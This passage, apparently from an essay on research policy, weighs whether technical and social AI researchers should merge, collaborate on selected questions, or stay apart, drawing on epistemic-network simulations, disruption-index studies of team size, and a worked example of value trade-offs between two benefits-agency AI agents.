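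In a simulated network called a cycle, each researcher sees the results of only two neighbours, while in a complete network each researcher sees everyone's results. Over 10,000 simulations at each group size, cycles settled on the better option more often but took much longer. A run of unlucky results in a cycle reaches only a few researchers, so the others keep testing.

Something similar could happen in AI research. If a few early studies suggested that officials can't supervise AI agents, a closely connected field might give up on such supervision before anyone tried training the officials better. Rapid change may make this worse. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, in *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, point out that if everyone takes the best current action, they are slower to learn that conditions have changed.

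But the advantage of sparse networks depends on the problem being hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested other values. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage was below two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups and grew when researchers collected less data per round.

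With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of simulations, and the cycle found it in all of them. The cycle took about a hundred times as long, averaging 1,977 rounds compared with 20 for the complete network.

Research on AI risk may well be hard in this sense, since many of its questions have few researchers and little data. In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) concludes that diverse opinions or behaviour consistently help with difficult problems in models and laboratory experiments. The drawbacks are slower agreement and sometimes polarisation.

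The model is still a poor fit for the divide between technical and social researchers, because the researchers in it all choose between the same two options and can use each other's data directly. A political scientist wouldn't repeat an engineer's failed experiment, even without hearing that it had failed. The argument works better against having every AI laboratory follow the same approach.

Two separate communities also don't form a sparse network. Ten researchers in a cycle have 10 of the 45 possible connections, while two fully connected groups of five with one link between them have 21. In networks of six, Zollman found that learning was less reliable when there were more connections and a researcher's contacts also knew each other. Unlucky results could therefore still spread through one of the two communities. Zollman also recommends limiting information only "without making the network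 disconnected".

Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest ways to keep options open without hiding results, such as having some researchers continue to test both options or requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. They also describe a model in which some participants only want to sway the others, and in that model better-connected networks did better. This matters for AI because companies have a stake in what researchers conclude about their products.

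### Small teams and disruptive research

Small teams may be more likely to open up new directions. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They scored each one by what later work cited:

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

For a paper, $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, $n_j$ is the number that cite both, and $n_k$ is the number that cite only its references. If these are 50, 20 and 30, $D$ is 0.3. A score near 1 means that the paper has drawn attention away from the work it built on, and a score near −1 means that it has developed that work.

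As team size rose from one to 50, the average disruptiveness ranking of the teams' work fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Papers with one author were 72% more likely than average to be among the most disruptive 5%, and papers with ten authors were 72% less likely. The pattern also held when the researchers compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes. It did not hold in engineering and computer science, possibly because the database left out conference papers, so the study is weak evidence about technical research on AI.

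James Evans, one of its authors, recommended in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders pay for many "smaller and largely disconnected efforts" in the hope that a few would succeed.

Critics have since found a serious problem with the measure. The more references a paper has, the more later papers will cite at least one of them, which pushes $D$ towards zero. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, note that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. When they accounted for such changes in 7.8 million articles, the effect of team size was very small, and it turned positive for papers with eight or more co-authors.

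In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied that these critics had counted only citations from a paper's first five years. Work by small teams often takes longer to attract attention. With the same controls but ten or more years of citations, larger teams again looked less disruptive.

The newest analysis, Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), supports the critics. They studied 47 million papers and found that larger teams cite more references. They then randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until the lists were about as long as those in single-author papers. After this adjustment, disruption rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or thirty.

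Huang and Xie also built a new index, which compares a paper with each of its references in turn and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It identifies Nobel Prize-winning papers and other recognised breakthroughs much better than the old index.

However, the new index may partly measure how often a paper is cited. Suppose a reference has about 200 citations, and a tenth of the papers that cite the new paper also cite this reference. Against that reference, a new paper with 1,000 citations scores 0.73, but one with 10 citations scores only 0.04. Larger teams get more citations on average, which could explain some of their lead. The test with deleted references doesn't use the new index, though, and it is enough to make the small-team advantage doubtful. Neither side has shown that adding an author changes how original a paper is.

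Even if small teams are more original, a small team can still mix disciplines. *Small Teams Think Deep*, a post about how the 2019 study came about, lists interdisciplinary research on controlling complex networks among the examples that inspired the study. Cummings describes a funder with $1.5 million who can support one team of 15 scientists or three teams of five. Each team of five could include both engineers and social researchers, and the evidence that extra members add less in groups with many disciplines also favours the three smaller teams.

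### When social research becomes decoration

A merger of two groups may favour the one with more money, people and prestige. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", or including research with people for show. A company might interview twenty users about a chatbot it has already decided to release, then quote them in the announcement.

People already take part in much AI research without being its subject. Bo and colleagues point out that when developers train a model on human ratings, the ratings are only a training signal. They also note that human-computer interaction grew out of computer science and engineering. When researchers from other traditions joined later, the field often sidelined or misinterpreted their qualitative methods, and it took deliberate advocacy to get those methods accepted.

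The larger group in a collaboration can have more influence simply because it has more members. In a simple model that Zollman reviews, people repeatedly average their opinion with those of their contacts. Suppose eight engineers think there is a 10% chance that officials will ignore an AI agent's errors, and two social researchers put it at 60%. If everyone listens equally to everyone, they will agree on 20%, even if only the social researchers have studied officials. According to the review, groups in this model do best when the most reliable people have the most connections, which suggests that the engineers should give the social researchers' view more weight on questions about officials.

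Unfair credit could also end the cooperation. *Promoting diverse collaborations* describes models in which members of one social group tend to get more credit for joint work, and people respond by collaborating mostly with members of their own group. The models cover social groups rather than disciplines, but a sociologist who is always a minor author on engineers' papers would have much the same reason to leave.

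These are good reasons to worry about the terms of joint work, but separation doesn't make social research any richer. It can also leave engineers' assumptions untested. Bo and colleagues describe how engineers developed ways for AI systems to explain their decisions, assuming that this would help people work with them. Studies with users later found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much and make worse decisions. Earlier contact between the two communities might have exposed the problem before engineers built so much on that assumption.

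Decoration may even be more likely when contact is shallow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when communities share conferences but avoid their disagreements, each can mention the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its methods. On a joint project, the social researchers can at least see whether their results changed anything.

Teams can also guard against human-washing by writing down, before a study begins, which results would change the system or delay its release. If no result would do either, the study is only for show. It would also help if the social researchers had their own budget, unlike the anthropologists at SynBERC, who depended on the biologists' centre for money.

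### Disagreements about values

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Suppose a benefits agency has to choose between two AI agents. Agent A wrongly rejects 2% of claims from every group. Agent B wrongly rejects 5% of claims from disabled people, who make a tenth of all claims, and 1% of the rest, which comes to 1.4% overall. One researcher prefers B because it harms fewer people, while another prefers A because B's errors fall much more heavily on disabled people.

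A joint team under pressure to give one answer might combine the two concerns in a single score, with lower scores being better:

$$\text{score} = e + \lambda g$$

Here $e$ is the overall error rate, $g$ is the gap between the groups and $\lambda$ is the weight on that gap. Agent A scores 2 and agent B scores $1.4 + 4\lambda$, so B wins if $\lambda$ is below 0.15 and A wins if it is above. No experiment can determine $\lambda$, so a team that publishes only the ranking has made a political choice that looks like a measurement.

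Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of danger a "forced synthesis". It is one reason they propose joint work on problems but don't argue for merging AI safety with AI ethics or reconciling their worldviews. They think separate communities can pursue independent lines of research that a merger might dilute. They also doubt a merger is feasible, because the communities have different priorities and sources of funding. They didn't test either point, and say that doing so would take fieldwork by sociologists and anthropologists.

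Different standards can also help research. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* finds it reasonable to expect that scientists will explore more approaches if they judge them by different but legitimate criteria. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, open conflict can reveal whose evidence a field treats as authoritative, though it can also turn into personal attacks.

But researchers can work together without sharing the same values. The two who disagree about the benefits agency can measure the error rates jointly, publish the result under both standards, and leave the choice to someone accountable to voters. They may need each other to do this, because an engineer working alone might have reported only the overall rates of 2% and 1.4%.

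Staying apart also preserves disagreements that aren't about values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that communities that avoid each other can entrench caricatures, such as the belief that ethics researchers deny what AI can do. These communities may also reinvent each other's concepts and neglect problems that lie between them.

This argument is strongest for safety and ethics, where people often disagree about which harms matter most. An economist and a machine-learning researcher studying how automation affects public budgets may have no such disagreement and need only each other's data.

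### How much contact each argument supports

If limited contact improves reliability on hard problems, groups testing rival answers to the same question should work separately and exchange results perhaps twice a year. Each group could commit to a minimum number of studies before an exchange, so that one early failure doesn't end a promising line of work. This arrangement wouldn't suit a study in which an engineer's test results determine whom a political scientist interviews the following week.

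Funders should prefer several small joint teams to one large centre if small teams are more original. If Huang and Xie are right, originality is no reason to avoid large teams, but the difficulty of coordinating them still is.

The arguments about status and values both support joint work on selected questions while keeping departments, journals and budgets separate. Social researchers could then refuse a bad project without risking their careers, and each community could keep judging the results by its own standards.

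Merging the two communities into one field would make sense only if all four arguments failed and most questions needed both technical and social researchers from start to finish, which many questions don't. For example, an engineer who protects models against attack and a historian of oil states would gain little from sharing a department.

Joint work on selected questions is also the easiest choice to reverse, because a team can disband once it has answered its question, while merged departments would be hard to separate.
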